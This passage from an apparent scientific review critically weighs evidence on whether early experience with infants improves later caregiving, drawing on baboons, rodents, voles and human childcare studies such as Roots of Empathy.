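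The results from the two colonies would be consistent if living among infants mattered more than being mothered. The Dutch females, who had mothers but no younger infants around them, lost more of their young, while the Texas females, who had no mothers but lived among infants from the age of two, did not. But the colonies differ in species and routine, and nobody recorded infant handling in either. Baboon mothers, like macaque mothers, seldom let others carry their infants, so whatever the Texas females learned, they may have learned mainly by watching.

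### Hardship in wild baboons

In the wild, a female can lose her mother but still have the rest of her group. Zipple and colleagues (2019), in *Intergenerational effects of early adversity on survival in wild baboons*, studied the offspring of such females in Amboseli, Kenya. They analysed whether 687 young baboons, born to 169 mothers between 1976 and 2017, survived to age four. For each mother, they recorded five possible hardships in her own early life: a drought in her first year, birth into a crowded group, a low-ranking mother, the death of her mother before she was four, and the birth of a younger sibling within 18 months of her own.

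Two of these hardships predicted whether a mother's offspring would survive years later. Her offspring were 44% more likely to die at any given age before four if she had been orphaned, and 42% more likely if she had had a sibling close in age. The statistical model accounted for the offspring's own hardships, and mothers did not tend to pass on the hardships they had experienced, apart from low rank. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for orphaned mothers runs from 10% to 90%.

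An orphan has fewer opportunities to see her mother care for a new baby, and Zipple and colleagues mention that these females may not have had time to learn from their mothers how to provide good care. They had no measurements of maternal care to test this. They instead favour the explanation that early hardship leaves a female in poor physical condition and so less able to feed and protect her young.

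The researchers looked at young whose mothers survived the first two years after the birth, and asked whether these young were more likely to die in that period if the mother herself died in the following two years. When the mother had been orphaned or had a sibling close in age, their risk of dying was 78% higher. These infants died while their mothers were still alive, so losing her was not the cause, but she may already have been in poor health. Among mothers with neither hardship, the risk was only 21% higher, which could easily be chance.

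Zipple and colleagues interpret this as a decline that affects only the mothers with a hard start. That contrast is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. If the true effect were the same in both groups, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in three. There is better evidence that hardship damages a female's health. Tung, Archie and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative early life adversity predicts longevity in wild baboons*, followed 196 females and found that those with three or more early hardships died a median of ten years earlier than those with at most one. The mothers in Zipple and colleagues' study are also not a typical sample of baboons with bad childhoods. According to Thayer and Sweetman (2019), in *How maternal adversity impacts offspring*, only half of the females born at Amboseli reach adulthood, so the worst affected probably never became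 mothers.

A parent's upbringing can also affect the young without any caregiving. Kinnally and Capitanio (2015), in *Paternal early experiences influence infant development through non-social mechanisms in Rhesus Macaques*, report that a father's nursery-rearing affects his infants by routes other than his behaviour towards them. They suggest changes carried in the sperm. Zipple and colleagues say they can't exclude a similar effect through the mother in Amboseli, though they consider poor maternal condition the simpler explanation.

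The findings on younger siblings are the best reason to doubt that a lack of practice explains the Amboseli results. A female baboon whose mother gave birth again within 18 months lived with an infant unusually early, yet her own young died more often. If living with an infant were the main thing a young female needed, the early sibling should have helped her, or at least done no harm. She may have been too small to learn much from the new baby, but she had probably also lost her mother's milk early, and practice with a sibling would not make up for that.

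## Rats, mice and voles: how contact with young changes the brain

Researchers can run experiments on rats and mice that are missing from the primate evidence. They can control which females meet infants, at what age and for how long. They can also remove the glands that produce pregnancy hormones, and record from single brain cells while a female learns to respond to young.

A mother rat or mouse builds a nest, licks her pups, crouches over them to nurse, and carries stray pups back in her mouth. Many experiments score only this last behaviour, called retrieval, because it is easy to count. Retrieving a pup takes much less skill than carrying a newborn chimpanzee all day, so these experiments measure whether a female will respond to infants more than how well she can handle them.

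### Virgin rats and unfamiliar pups

An adult rat that has never had pups usually avoids them at first. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed that this changes if virgin rats live with pups continuously. In such experiments, staff keep swapping in freshly fed pups because a virgin has no milk. For the first few days the female sniffs the pups and keeps away. Then she begins to tolerate them lying close by, and after roughly a week she licks them, retrieves them and crouches over them much as a mother does. Researchers call this process sensitisation.

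Sensitisation does not depend on the hormones of pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl (2026) report in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* that it occurs in males, and even in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland. A week is also too short for getting older to explain the change. This is much cleaner evidence that contact with infants changes behaviour than anything from the vervets or the Wisconsin mothers, whose own behaviour partly determined how much contact they had.

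Rats just past weaning respond to pups sooner than adults do, often within a day or two. Adult virgins therefore seem to have acquired a wariness that juveniles lack. Similarly, juvenile mice of both sexes look after pups, but adult virgin males typically attack them. If monkeys are at all like this, a female might get used to infants more easily when she is young, apart from any skill she picks up.

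Not every adult virgin is wary, though. Herrenkohl and Lisk (1973), in *The effects of sensitization and social isolation on maternal behavior*, gave foster pups to 67 virgin rats, and 33 of them retrieved the pups at the first test. These pups were five to ten days old, so the result may not hold for newborns. They used only the other 34 rats to study how exposure induces care. That is a sensible way to study how reluctant females change, but such experiments don't show that virgin rats in general need a week's preparation.

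Contact with pups reduces fear of them. In a virgin female mouse, a pup's distress calls activate a pathway that carries an unpleasant signal, and repeated exposure to pups weakens it. Contact also becomes rewarding. Mother rats will press a lever to get pups, sometimes more often than they press it for cocaine.

Reward seems to shape how a female later treats pups. Jamieson and Kohl describe recordings from virgin mice showing that cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, were most active when the mice touched a pup. This activity declined as the mice became more efficient at retrieving pups. When researchers silenced the cells only during contact, the mice retrieved pups less well afterwards. So at least part of the improvement comes from interacting with pups, and merely being near them would probably not have the same effect.

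### What the hormones do

A pregnant rat does not need a week of contact with another female's pups before she can care for her own. *A Model*, a review of rat maternal behaviour, describes how even a first-time mother helps to expel her pups at delivery. Pregnant rats also build nests and eat the afterbirth. By the end of a first pregnancy, female mice already respond to pups as well as mothers do.

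The order in which hormones change affects how females care for pups. Progesterone and oestradiol both rise during pregnancy, and progesterone drops sharply around birth. In rats without ovaries, injections of oestradiol shorten the time a female takes to start caring for pups. If she first receives progesterone for four to ten days, a smaller dose of oestradiol is enough. In mice, care begins within hours if oestradiol is given after progesterone is withdrawn, but prolonged exposure to oestradiol makes females worse at retrieving pups and building nests.

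Both hormones act on the medial preoptic area, a small region in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. Rats with damage there stop retrieving and licking pups and building nests, although they can still move and perceive normally. When researchers deleted the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone from one group of cells in this region in mice, pregnancy no longer increased care for pups.

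Birth also stimulates caregiving through oxytocin, the hormone that rose in young bonobos after they handled infants. In rats and sheep, blocking oxytocin delays the start of maternal behaviour. Mice that lack the hormone or its receptor are slow to begin caring for pups, but once they start, they differ little from other mothers.

Early experiments found that rats still mothered their pups after a Caesarean delivery. More recent work finds that these rats take longer to retrieve their pups and lick them less, and that extra oxytocin partly corrects this. Meier's rhesus monkeys mothered badly only after surgical deliveries. They may have missed the same hormonal signal, although pain alone may explain their behavior.

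### Maternal memory

Some effects of caring for pups outlast the hormonal state around birth. To show this, researchers usually take a rat's pups away, wait some weeks, and then give her foster pups. If she begins caring for them sooner than an inexperienced female would, researchers call this maternal memory. "Memory" is used loosely here, since she may not remember any particular pups.

According to Jamieson and Kohl, the changes that sensitisation produces in virgin females can last for weeks or months, so a female can form this memory without pregnancy or birth. This is the closest rodent parallel to the rhesus mothers, themselves raised without mothers, who accepted a first infant after months of contact and then cared normally for the next.

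The parallel is weaker for an animal's second litter, because she is exposed to pregnancy hormones again. A rat that does better the second time may be using what she retained from the first litter, responding to the new hormones, or both. Jamieson and Kohl regard this as unresolved.

### Rats raised in cups

Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001) studied how growing up without a mother affects a female rat's own mothering. They raised female pups artificially, away from mother and littermates, with milk delivered through a tube. Some pups received little touch, while others got extra stroking in place of a mother's licking. When these females had litters as adults, they licked and crouched over their pups less than normally reared mothers did. Extra stroking in infancy made the deficit smaller but did not remove it.

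Being stroked with a brush could not have taught the females how to look after a pup, so touch in infancy must have affected them in some more general way. The effect of stroking also suggests that some of the harm to Harlow's monkeys came directly from the lack of touch, although the rats' deficit was far milder.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that early experience and adult emotional behaviour each influenced mothering independently of the other. Artificial rearing therefore probably does not impair mothering only by making animals more anxious as adults, though a statistical adjustment can only account for the anxiety that the tests measured.

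The artificially reared females raised their own daughters, who later treated their litters much as their mothers had.

Ordinary differences in how much rat mothers lick their pups also tend to carry over to their daughters. In 1999 Darlene Francis and colleagues cross-fostered pups between high-licking and low-licking mothers. Daughters born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones licked their own pups a lot, and daughters moved the other way licked little. The licking a female received therefore mattered more than her ancestry, much as growing up with an abusive foster mother mattered for rhesus females.

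Meaney (2001), senior author on that experiment, links the effect to the oxytocin receptor gene. On this account, licking changes how active the gene is in a female pup's brain, and she later responds differently to her own young.

Prairie voles complicate this account. Both parents care for the young, and older offspring help. *Intergenerational transmission of alloparental behavior and oxytocin and vasopressin receptor distribution* also used fostering. Young voles' care for pups followed the behaviour of the parents that reared them, while their oxytocin receptors tended to resemble those of their genetic parents. Upbringing can evidently change how a vole treats pups without a matching change in the number of receptors.

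### Learning to hear a pup

A mouse pup outside the nest makes ultrasonic distress calls, which its mother uses to find it. Most virgin mice that have never been around pups ignore the calls. After a few days in a cage with a mother and her litter, many start retrieving pups.

Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, tested whether oxytocin makes virgin mice start retrieving pups sooner. Within 12 hours of moving in with a mother and litter, 20 of 36 virgins given oxytocin had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of 27 given salt water. In another group, the researchers used light to activate light-sensitive oxytocin cells, and five of seven mice retrieved pups.

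Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during tests to start retrieving them, but it took longer. It made no clear difference after two days, but after six days 9 of 19 had retrieved pups with oxytocin, compared with 2 of 16 without it. The hormone seems to help a female learn faster from contact with pups, but it doesn't replace that contact.

Some of this learning takes place in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, and mainly on the left side. When Marlin and colleagues temporarily silenced the left auditory cortex of experienced females, their retrieval success fell from 97% to 49%. Silencing the right side had no significant effect, but they tested this in only five animals. Delivering oxytocin directly into the left auditory cortex of inexperienced virgins was enough to speed up retrieval, with 12 of 16 retrieving within 12 hours,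 compared with 3 of 11 controls.

Recordings from single cells suggest how experience changes the response to pup calls. A call triggers both excitation, which makes a cell fire, and inhibition, which holds it back. In inexperienced virgins the two are poorly matched, and the cell hardly responds. In mothers and experienced virgins, inhibition closely follows the rise and fall of excitation, so the cell fires at the same precise moments each time the female hears the call. Responses to plain tones were similar in all the females, so the experienced ones did not simply have more sensitive hearing. When the researchers played calls to virgins while supplying oxytocin, the cells shifted towards the experienced pattern over the next few hours.

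*Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* (2023) describes a check on this in which all the virgins received a form of oxytocin that stays inactive until light strikes it. Those with the light on in their left auditory cortex retrieved more within 12 hours than those with the light off, so the infusion itself did not cause the difference.

Once a female has learned to retrieve pups, she seems to need oxytocin much less. Marlin and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex of eight experienced females, and all eight still retrieved. Their success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop was not statistically significant, but a test on eight animals could easily miss a real decline of that size. Still, the result agrees with findings in mice that lack oxytocin, which are slow to start but nearly normal afterwards.

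### Living with a mother, and watching one

Virgins that share a cage with a mother and litter could be learning from the pups, the mother, or both. To separate the mother's effect from that of the pups, Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, housed 14 virgins with a mother and her pups and 10 with pups alone. Those housed with a mother began retrieving pups reliably on the second day, earlier than the others, so a virgin can learn from pups alone but learns faster with a mother present.

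Days of continuous video showed that when a virgin left the nest, the mother chased her back towards the pups. This happened hundreds of times, but rarely when there were no pups in the cage. Virgins that mothers chased more on the first day were also retrieving pups more by the end of that day. That correlation could partly reflect differences between the virgins, but the mothers seem to have increased the virgins' contact with pups, whether or not this amounts to teaching.

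Carcea and colleagues then tested whether watching is enough for virgins to learn to retrieve pups. Virgins that did not live with a mother watched one retrieve pups ten times a day for four days. About half an hour after each session, the researchers tested whether the virgin would retrieve pups herself, and counted her as having learned if she did so at least once over the four days.

| Between the virgin and the mother | Virgins that retrieved |
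| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgins without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

The difference between the transparent and the opaque barrier is convincing. If seeing the mother had no effect, a gap at least that large in favour of the transparent barrier would occur less than one time in 700. Contact with pups can't explain the gap, because all the virgins met pups during their own tests. But those tests also gave each virgin repeated chances to practise, so none of them learned by watching alone.

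The result from virgins without oxytocin receptors is weaker evidence. Three of ten learned, compared with 12 of 19 in the comparison group, and a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A better test blocked the receptors only in the left auditory cortex before each viewing. Two of ten virgins then learned, compared with seven of nine given salt water.

Watching also activated cells in the region of the hypothalamus that produces oxytocin. Some of these cells fired again later, when the virgin retrieved a pup herself. The activity increased only in virgins that went on to learn, though the comparison included just three learners and five non-learners.

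There may be a simpler explanation than that the virgins imitated the mother. Jamieson and Kohl mention a recent experiment in which virgin mice became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that were not caring for pups. If that result holds up, the sight of other mice may just stimulate a female's oxytocin system, so that she learns faster the next time she meets a pup, without needing to understand or copy what she saw. The same could be true of the caged rhesus females who had watched other mothers.

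### Trained virgins compared with mothers

Experienced virgin mice can retrieve pups as well as mothers do and still respond differently to pup calls. McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, compared mothers, inexperienced virgins, and experienced virgins that had lived with a mother and litter for three to six days. The experienced virgins retrieved pups as successfully and as quickly as the mothers. The researchers then put each mouse in an arena without pups or pup smells, where one loudspeaker played pup calls and another played white noise. Over two minutes, mothers preferred the pup calls, but neither group of virgins did.

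The equal success at retrieving is weak evidence of equal ability, because the comparison included only virgins and mothers that retrieved at least 70% of pups. The loudspeaker result is more interesting, because a trained virgin may respond to the calls mainly when she can also smell a pup, whereas a mother responds to the sound itself.

McRae and colleagues also mapped which brain regions were active together after the mice heard pup calls. Mothers had fewer links between regions than inexperienced virgins, but the links were stronger. Trained virgins fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The mothers had reared two litters to weaning, so they had spent weeks with pups, while the trained virgins had spent days. This makes it misleading to call the mothers' behaviour innate and the trained virgins' learned, as McRae and colleagues do. The mothers may have differed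 because of pregnancy or because they had more practice. Virgins that had lived with two successive litters until weaning would make a fairer comparison.

### Do young helpers become better parents?

Sensitisation shows that contact with pups makes a female more willing to care for pups soon afterwards. For the learning-to-mother hypothesis to hold, this benefit must also last from youth until she has her own litter and add to the effects of pregnancy hormones.

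Caring for pups as a juvenile may not make a rat a better mother later. Researchers gave newly weaned females foster pups for four or eight days, then watched them with their own litters as adults. Eight days of juvenile experience had no effect on their mothering, and four days made it worse. The harm may be a chance result, since it's hard to see why four days would do harm when eight did not. Perhaps practice adds little because pregnancy already makes first-time rat mothers competent.

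Prairie voles are a better model for tamarins, because young voles normally stay at home and help. In *Alloparenting experience affects future parental behavior and reproductive success in prairie voles*, juveniles cared for zero, one or two litters of siblings, then formed pairs as adults in seven combinations of experience. Pups with at least one experienced parent gained weight faster during some periods of development. Males that had cared for one litter licked their pups more than males that had cared for either none or two.

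Other measures showed the opposite pattern. Inexperienced females paired with inexperienced males spent more time in the nest with their pups. They may have needed longer to do the same job, or been less willing to leave, rather than being better mothers. Researchers who count time spent on care as a sign of competence, as in several of the monkey studies, could therefore rank less competent caregivers above more competent ones.

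The growth result is the most useful because it concerns the pups themselves. One litter of practice seems to have helped about as much as two, as we would expect if the threshold is low, like the one proposed for cotton-top tamarins. But the study compared many outcomes in many kinds of pair, and an advantage that appears only at certain ages could be due to chance. Even if the advantage is real, slower growth is a much smaller problem than the deaths of all the infants of inexperienced tamarins.

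The evidence from mandarin voles is a little more favourable. In *The effect of alloparental experience and care*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2013) kept young voles in their parents' cage so they could look after the next litter. The females later gave their own pups more care than control females did. They were also more active in a new place and more inclined to investigate strangers, so caring for siblings may have made them bolder in general. Staying with their parents could also have affected them, unless the control voles stayed too.

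Voles that had received care from older siblings also became more attentive parents. In a family where every litter helps with the next, most animals would both receive and give such care, so an observer could easily mistake some of the benefit of receiving it for an effect of practice.

In Mongolian gerbils, familiarity with pups may matter most just after the pups are born. *Effects of experience on the parental responses of male Mongolian gerbils* reports that males with no earlier experience of pups avoided them on the day they were born, whereas males familiar with pups did not. According to Saltzman (2009), females become less aggressive towards pups if they live with their birth family. But the family includes parents and sisters as well as pups, so contact with pups may not be the reason.

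### What is built in, and what contact adds

The basic circuitry for care seems to develop without practice. Jamieson and Kohl report that juvenile laboratory mice suddenly start looking after pups between the 14th and 15th day of life, regardless of earlier social experience or ovarian hormones. At the same age, cells in the medial preoptic area begin responding to pups, after the brain's immune cells have pruned the connections of these preoptic cells. This happens in both sexes long before they can breed, which fits the looser version of the by-product hypothesis, in which responsiveness to infants starts early.

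Adult virgin mice also have the circuitry for caregiving, even if they ignore pups. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) describes a group of hypothalamic cells that increase care in virgin females when researchers activate them artificially. Activating them also switched on known parenting cells in the medial preoptic area of both virgins and mothers, with no pups present. In mothers, the share of these parenting cells that were active rose from under 8% to 48%. Virgin mice therefore don't need practice to build the connections for caregiving, although something usually has to activate them.

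Hormones can prompt a female to care for pups around birth, and contact with pups can do so at other times. Contact reduces her fear, makes pups rewarding and sharpens her response to their calls, so she begins caring for them sooner. It also makes her care harder to disrupt. Hunger can cause an inexperienced virgin mouse to neglect or attack pups, because the brain cells that drive feeding inhibit cells in the medial preoptic area. Going without food does not provoke attacks in virgins already sensitised to pups.

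## Human children who look after younger children

A human mother often has several dependent children at once. Most primate mothers stop feeding their young at weaning, but a weaned human child needs food from others for years, and the next baby usually arrives in the meantime. Hrdy cites the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's calculation that raising a child in a foraging society until it produces as much as it eats takes about 13 million calories. A mother can't find that much on top of her own food, so she needs help. In many societies, other children do much of the baby care.

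Girls in these societies get far more practice with infants than most young macaques do. Researchers cannot raise girls without access to babies to test how experience affects caregiving, so the human evidence comes from comparisons between societies, a chance shortage of daughters in one part of Kenya, and a school programme that brings babies into classrooms.

### How much care children give

In *Infant allocare in traditional societies*, Kramer and Veile recorded what people were doing at set times of day in a Maya farming village in Mexico, in 1992 and 2011, and among the Savanna Pumé, hunter-gatherers in Venezuela. They counted nursing, feeding, carrying, holding and grooming as direct care. Across 27 nursing infants, mothers gave an average of 57% of this care and other people gave 43%. The table compares their three samples with figures they cite for other societies.

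| Society | Share from people other than the mother | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efe, central Africa | 60% | Care at 18 weeks |
| Maya village, 1992 | 52% | Direct care of nursing infants |
| Aka, central Africa | About 50% | Holding in camp, at 1–4 months |
| Maya village, 2011 | 43% | Direct care of nursing infants |
| Savanna Pumé, Venezuela | 34% | Direct care of nursing infants |
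| Hadza, Tanzania | 31% | Holding over the first four years |
| !Kung, Kalahari | 20–25% | Physical contact in the first 20 months |

The measures and ages differ, so small gaps between societies mean little. In Kramer and Veile's samples, siblings gave more care than fathers, grandmothers or other relatives. Their share of direct care ranged from 11% among the Pumé to 37% in the Maya village in 1992. Children aged 7 to 14 did the most child care, spending up to 16% of the day on it. Observers worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., so this is up to about an hour and three quarters.

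In some other societies, children do even more of the child care. Bridgers and Fox (2024), in *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, cite a study of the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of the Congo Basin in which children and adolescents provided roughly 54% of child care. In a study of the Hadza, 44 girls and 12 boys helped to look after children, and girls held infants most between the ages of 8 and 12. Like young vervets, these girls practiced caring for infants years before they could have their own.

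People in industrial societies get much less experience of looking after younger children. Bridgers and Fox cite a national sample of American households with children, 22% of which included both a teenager and a child under 12. The teenager regularly helped with child care in only 20% of those households, or about 4% of the whole sample. This figure leaves out paid babysitting, and a larger share of people will have looked after younger children at some point in their youth, but many people probably never hold a baby for long until they have one.

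School takes up much of the time when children could otherwise look after younger ones. In the Maya village, regular schooling arrived between 1992 and 2011, and the share of infant care from people other than the mother fell from 52% to 43%, although with so few infants this drop could be due to chance. Unwillingness doesn't seem to be the main reason children don't help more. When the Covid-19 pandemic kept British families at home, mothers who had older children in the household got more help from them than from fathers or grandparents.

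### Do girls who helped have more surviving children?

The Maya village also provides a rare long-term test of the learning-to-mother hypothesis in people. Kramer and Veile had records of how much time girls spent on child care in 1992, and followed the same girls' reproductive histories for the next 20 years. Those who had helped more did not have more surviving children. Girls who had spent 5–15% of their time on child care seemed to have somewhat more, with diminishing returns, but those who had spent over 20% had no more than those who had spent less. Kramer and Veile call the result inconclusive.

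The pattern looks a little like the threshold proposed for cotton-top tamarins, in which some practice helps but further practice adds nothing. But the number of surviving children is a poor measure of maternal competence in this village, because about 96% of infants survive and the number mostly reflects how many children a woman bore. A girl could have learned a great deal about babies from her brothers and sisters without later having more children of her own.

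Infant deaths would be a more sensitive measure among the Pumé, who lose 35% of their children in infancy. But many of these deaths occur in the wet season, when food runs short and disease spreads, and skill in handling babies doesn't help much with either. It would also be hard to find Pumé girls with no practice at childcare for comparison, since an infant has nine caretakers on average besides its mother.

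### Boys who did their sisters' work

Looking after babies might also change how children treat people in general. Whiting and Edwards (1973), in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Sex Differences in the Behavior of Children*, analysed observations of 134 children aged 3 to 11 in six communities, in Kenya, Okinawa, India, the Philippines, Mexico and New England. Field teams had watched each child for five minutes at a time, about 17 times on average.

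Between the ages of three and six, girls and boys did not consistently differ in how often they offered others help or comfort. Between seven and eleven, girls offered both more often, and they also looked after infants more than boys did. Whiting and Edwards argue that looking after infants accounts for much of the difference in help and comfort. The New England girls, who did little infant care, offered help and comfort less than girls anywhere else in the study. In Nyansongo, the Kenyan community, half of the boys aged five and over looked after infants, and boys there offered more help and comfort than Whiting and Edwards had expected.

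They also think that the late appearance of the sex difference counts against an innate cause, but this argument is weak because some innate sex differences, such as beards, also appear late. The comparison between communities isn't much stronger, because a New England town and a Kenyan farming settlement differ in many ways, including how much of the day children spend in school.

This measure of kindness also depends on whom a child is with. Children in all the communities mostly offered babies help, comfort and friendly attention, and were more likely to wrestle with other children or insult them. A girl who spends the afternoon with a baby will score as kinder than her brother who spends it with his friends, even if the two would behave the same way in the same company. To find out whether caring for a baby changes a child, researchers have to watch the child when the baby isn't there.

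In 1968 the anthropologist Carol Ember was working among the Luo around Oyugis in western Kenya, where by chance an unusually large number of families had an infant but no daughter of the right age to look after it. Mothers gave the job to sons instead. Ember compared boys who did a lot of child care and housework with girls and with a matched group of boys who did little of this work. She observed the children when they were not working. She published the study in 1973, and Whiting and Edwards summarise it.

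Boys who did a lot of this work were less aggressive than the other boys and less inclined to order people about for their own ends. They also asked for help and attention less often, and were more likely to tell other children to follow the rules or do what was good for the group. These differences were all significant at the 1% level. But Ember did not find the difference she had predicted in how much the boys helped and comforted others, the behaviour that looking after a baby should most obviously encourage.

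It isn't clear that looking after babies caused the rest of the difference in behaviour. Ember's groups differed in housework as well as child care, and both kinds of work kept a boy at home, near his mother and away from other boys. Chores that took boys out of the homestead, such as fetching water and firewood, made little difference to their behaviour. The home-based work could have had its effect through contact with babies, or because the boys spent less time in the rough company of boys their own age.

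### Was it as good as random?

Luck largely determined which families had no suitable daughter, but mothers could influence which boys did the work. A mother with three sons could pick the gentlest, and one whose only son was a bully might have borrowed a niece instead. Matching the two groups of boys can't fully correct for such choices.

Because chance determined which boys in Ember's study lacked a sister of the right age, the study could support a better comparison, between all the boys who lacked such a sister and all those who had one, whatever work they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the boys without such a sister did the work and 20% of the others did, and that aggressive acts were 3 per 100 lower in the first group. Lacking a sister would have changed the work of only 60% of the boys, so to produce that difference, the work would have to have reduced aggressive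 acts among those boys by 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 per 100. A mother's choice between her sons couldn't distort this figure, because the comparison includes the sons she didn't choose.

The Luo study's conclusion would still be wrong if having no sister near his age affected a boy in ways other than making him mind the baby. That is quite likely, because he would also lack a playmate. Even with these faults, the study is better evidence than a simple correlation between helping and behaviour, since most of the boys probably minded babies only because they had no sister to do it.

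### Babies in the classroom

Researchers have used Roots of Empathy, a Canadian school programme, to run randomised tests of whether contact with a baby makes children kinder. A parent and baby from the neighbourhood visit a class about once a month for a school year. In 27 lessons built around these visits, the children follow the baby's development, talk about what it may be feeling, and learn to think about other people's feelings in the same way.

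Connolly, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *A cluster randomised controlled trial and evaluation and cost-effectiveness analysis*, randomly divided 74 primary schools in Northern Ireland into two equal groups. One group ran the programme with a class of eight- to nine-year-olds, and the other carried on as usual. Teachers rated the children's behaviour before the programme, at its end, and one, two and three years later.

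At the end, the children who had taken part were slightly more prosocial, meaning helpful and considerate. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so the average child in the programme would rank above about 58% of the children in the other schools. Difficult behaviour was 0.16 standard deviations lower. The p-values were 0.045 and 0.060, so the evidence for either effect is fairly weak, especially as the trial had two main outcomes and so two chances of finding an effect by chance.

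The improvement in prosocial behaviour had disappeared a year later. The differences in difficult behaviour at the three follow-ups (0.14, 0.13 and 0.14) were nearly as large as at first but were not statistically significant, partly because children had dropped out of the study.

Some of the initial effect may have come from how the teachers judged the children. They knew whether a baby had visited their class that year, and those who had enjoyed the visits may have looked for signs of improvement. If the children had new teachers the next year, that could explain why the prosocial effect disappeared so quickly, but not why the difference in difficult behaviour stayed about the same, if that difference is real.

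Connolly and colleagues found no effect on empathy, on how well children recognised emotions or controlled their anger, or on bullying. The children could name more reasons why a baby might cry, but the lessons had taught them this directly. The number of siblings a child had made no clear difference to the results. If meeting a baby were what mattered, one might expect children with no baby brothers or sisters at home to benefit most, although a count of siblings doesn't distinguish older from younger ones. Connolly and colleagues suggest that the whole class came to care about its baby, and that this changed what the children expected of each other.

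They also pooled seven earlier evaluations from Canada, Scotland and Australia. On average, prosocial behaviour was 0.13 higher at the end of the programme and aggression was 0.18 lower, again with no clear effect on empathy. Only one of the seven, a Canadian trial, had assigned schools or classes at random. It followed the children for three years. By then the reduction in aggression had shrunk from 0.25 to 0.06, and the children who had done the programme were 0.12 less prosocial than the others.

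In its own research summary, Roots of Empathy (2022) correctly reports that aggression in that trial was lower up to three years after the programme, but only about a quarter of the original difference remained. The worse prosocial behaviour is probably not a concern either, because it could easily be due to chance. Connolly and colleagues give that estimate a margin of error of 0.05 either way, which seems much too small. None of the seven evaluations had more than 785 children, and a simple comparison of that many would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way.

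The programme is a weak test of practice at caregiving because the children see a baby perhaps nine times, with its parent present, and never have to look after it. A Maya ten-year-old may care for a baby more than that in a week. The trials show that a little supervised contact has small, mostly short-lived effects on behaviour, but they did not test the effects of daily responsibility for a baby.

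### Women who grew up in institutions

The care a girl receives may matter more to how she later treats her own children than any practice she gets. In *Institutional rearing, parenting difficulties and marital support*, Quinton, Rutter and Liddle (1984) followed 94 girls who had grown up in children's institutions because their parents could not care for them, and 51 girls from the general population. They interviewed the women at ages 21 to 27 and watched those with young children at home. Severe parenting difficulties were much more common among the women from institutions.

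Lack of contact with children is an unlikely explanation, since girls in an institution live among other children, though not necessarily babies, and so were more like peer-reared monkeys than isolated ones in that respect. The institutions may not have been the cause either. The girls were there because their families had broken down, so many had probably been badly cared for before they arrived, and some may have inherited whatever had made their parents struggle. Women who grow up in care also tend to have less money and education as adults, which makes raising a child harder.

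Many of the difficulties seem to have been avoidable. Quinton and colleagues describe a "powerful protective effect" of good living conditions and of support from a "non-deviant" husband, roughly one without serious social problems of his own. As with the motherless rhesus monkeys who cared normally for a second infant, a bad start evidently didn't determine how these women would behave as mothers. A good husband can share the work, lend money and stay calm when a baby won't stop screaming, even if his wife has no earlier practice at caring for children.

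The husband's effect is probably smaller than it looks. Women who were already coping better would have found it easier to attract and keep a supportive partner, and severe trouble with the children could drive a partner away.

### Inexperience and depression around birth

Bridgers and Fox have more recently linked practice to the mother's mood rather than her skill. Estimates suggest that up to 17.7% of mothers have depression, anxiety or a related disorder during pregnancy or in the year after birth. Bridgers and Fox think modern family life contributes to these disorders because mothers have their children closer together, get less help from relatives, and have looked after few babies before their own.

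They propose two routes from inexperience to depression. A woman who has cared for babies should be more confident that she can manage and have a more realistic idea of what is coming. There are data linking both confidence and expectations to mothers' mental health. Mothers who feel confident about parenting have fewer of these disorders, particularly with a first baby, and a large gap between a mother's expectations and her experience can play a major part in her depression.

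The idea that practice raises a mother's confidence is conjecture. Bridgers and Fox call it "probable" rather than established, and they found no study that directly linked experience of child care before motherhood to these disorders. They also cite the poor mothering of captive primates, but the worst of those mothers had lacked far more than practice. Even the link between confidence and mood is hard to interpret, because a mother may well lose her confidence as a result of being depressed.

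Some of the figures that Bridgers and Fox cite don't fit well with the idea that practice protects against these disorders. The rate is about 3% in Singapore and 38% in Chile, and it may be higher in countries where women have more children. Girls in those countries should have more younger siblings to look after, so if practice gave strong protection, the rate there should be lower. Bridgers and Fox suggest that some of these countries have lost the old networks of helpers without yet gaining public support for parents. That could be right, but it concerns help rather than practice. They also cite an American study in which mothers with more children had more severe symptoms of depression. Those mothers had more experience with babies, but they also had more work.

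Bridgers and Fox think mothers in hunter-gatherer societies are probably depressed less often, but this isn't clear. One small study of Hadza women found a lot of unhappiness, pain and anxiety around childbirth. The study mostly concerned physical pain rather than lasting low mood, so it doesn't settle the question.

The evidence on support is better. Depression around birth is consistently more common among women with little support, especially from their mothers' side of the family. A simple survey of past experience could therefore mislead. A woman who helped to raise four younger siblings has four people who may help her later, so she could be less depressed than an only child even if the babysitting taught her nothing.

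Researchers could test the idea much more easily in women than in tamarins. They could randomly split women expecting a first baby into two groups, offer one group regular time looking after someone else's baby and the other the same amount of company without a baby, and compare the groups' moods after birth. This would show whether practice shortly before motherhood helps, though it would not reproduce a childhood spent among infants.

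### What caring costs the child

Kramer and Veile checked whether children aged 3 to 15 who did more child care spent less time on play, on work such as farming or foraging, or on education where there were schools. They found a clear trade-off only among Maya children in 1992, who played about 40 minutes less for each extra hour of child care.

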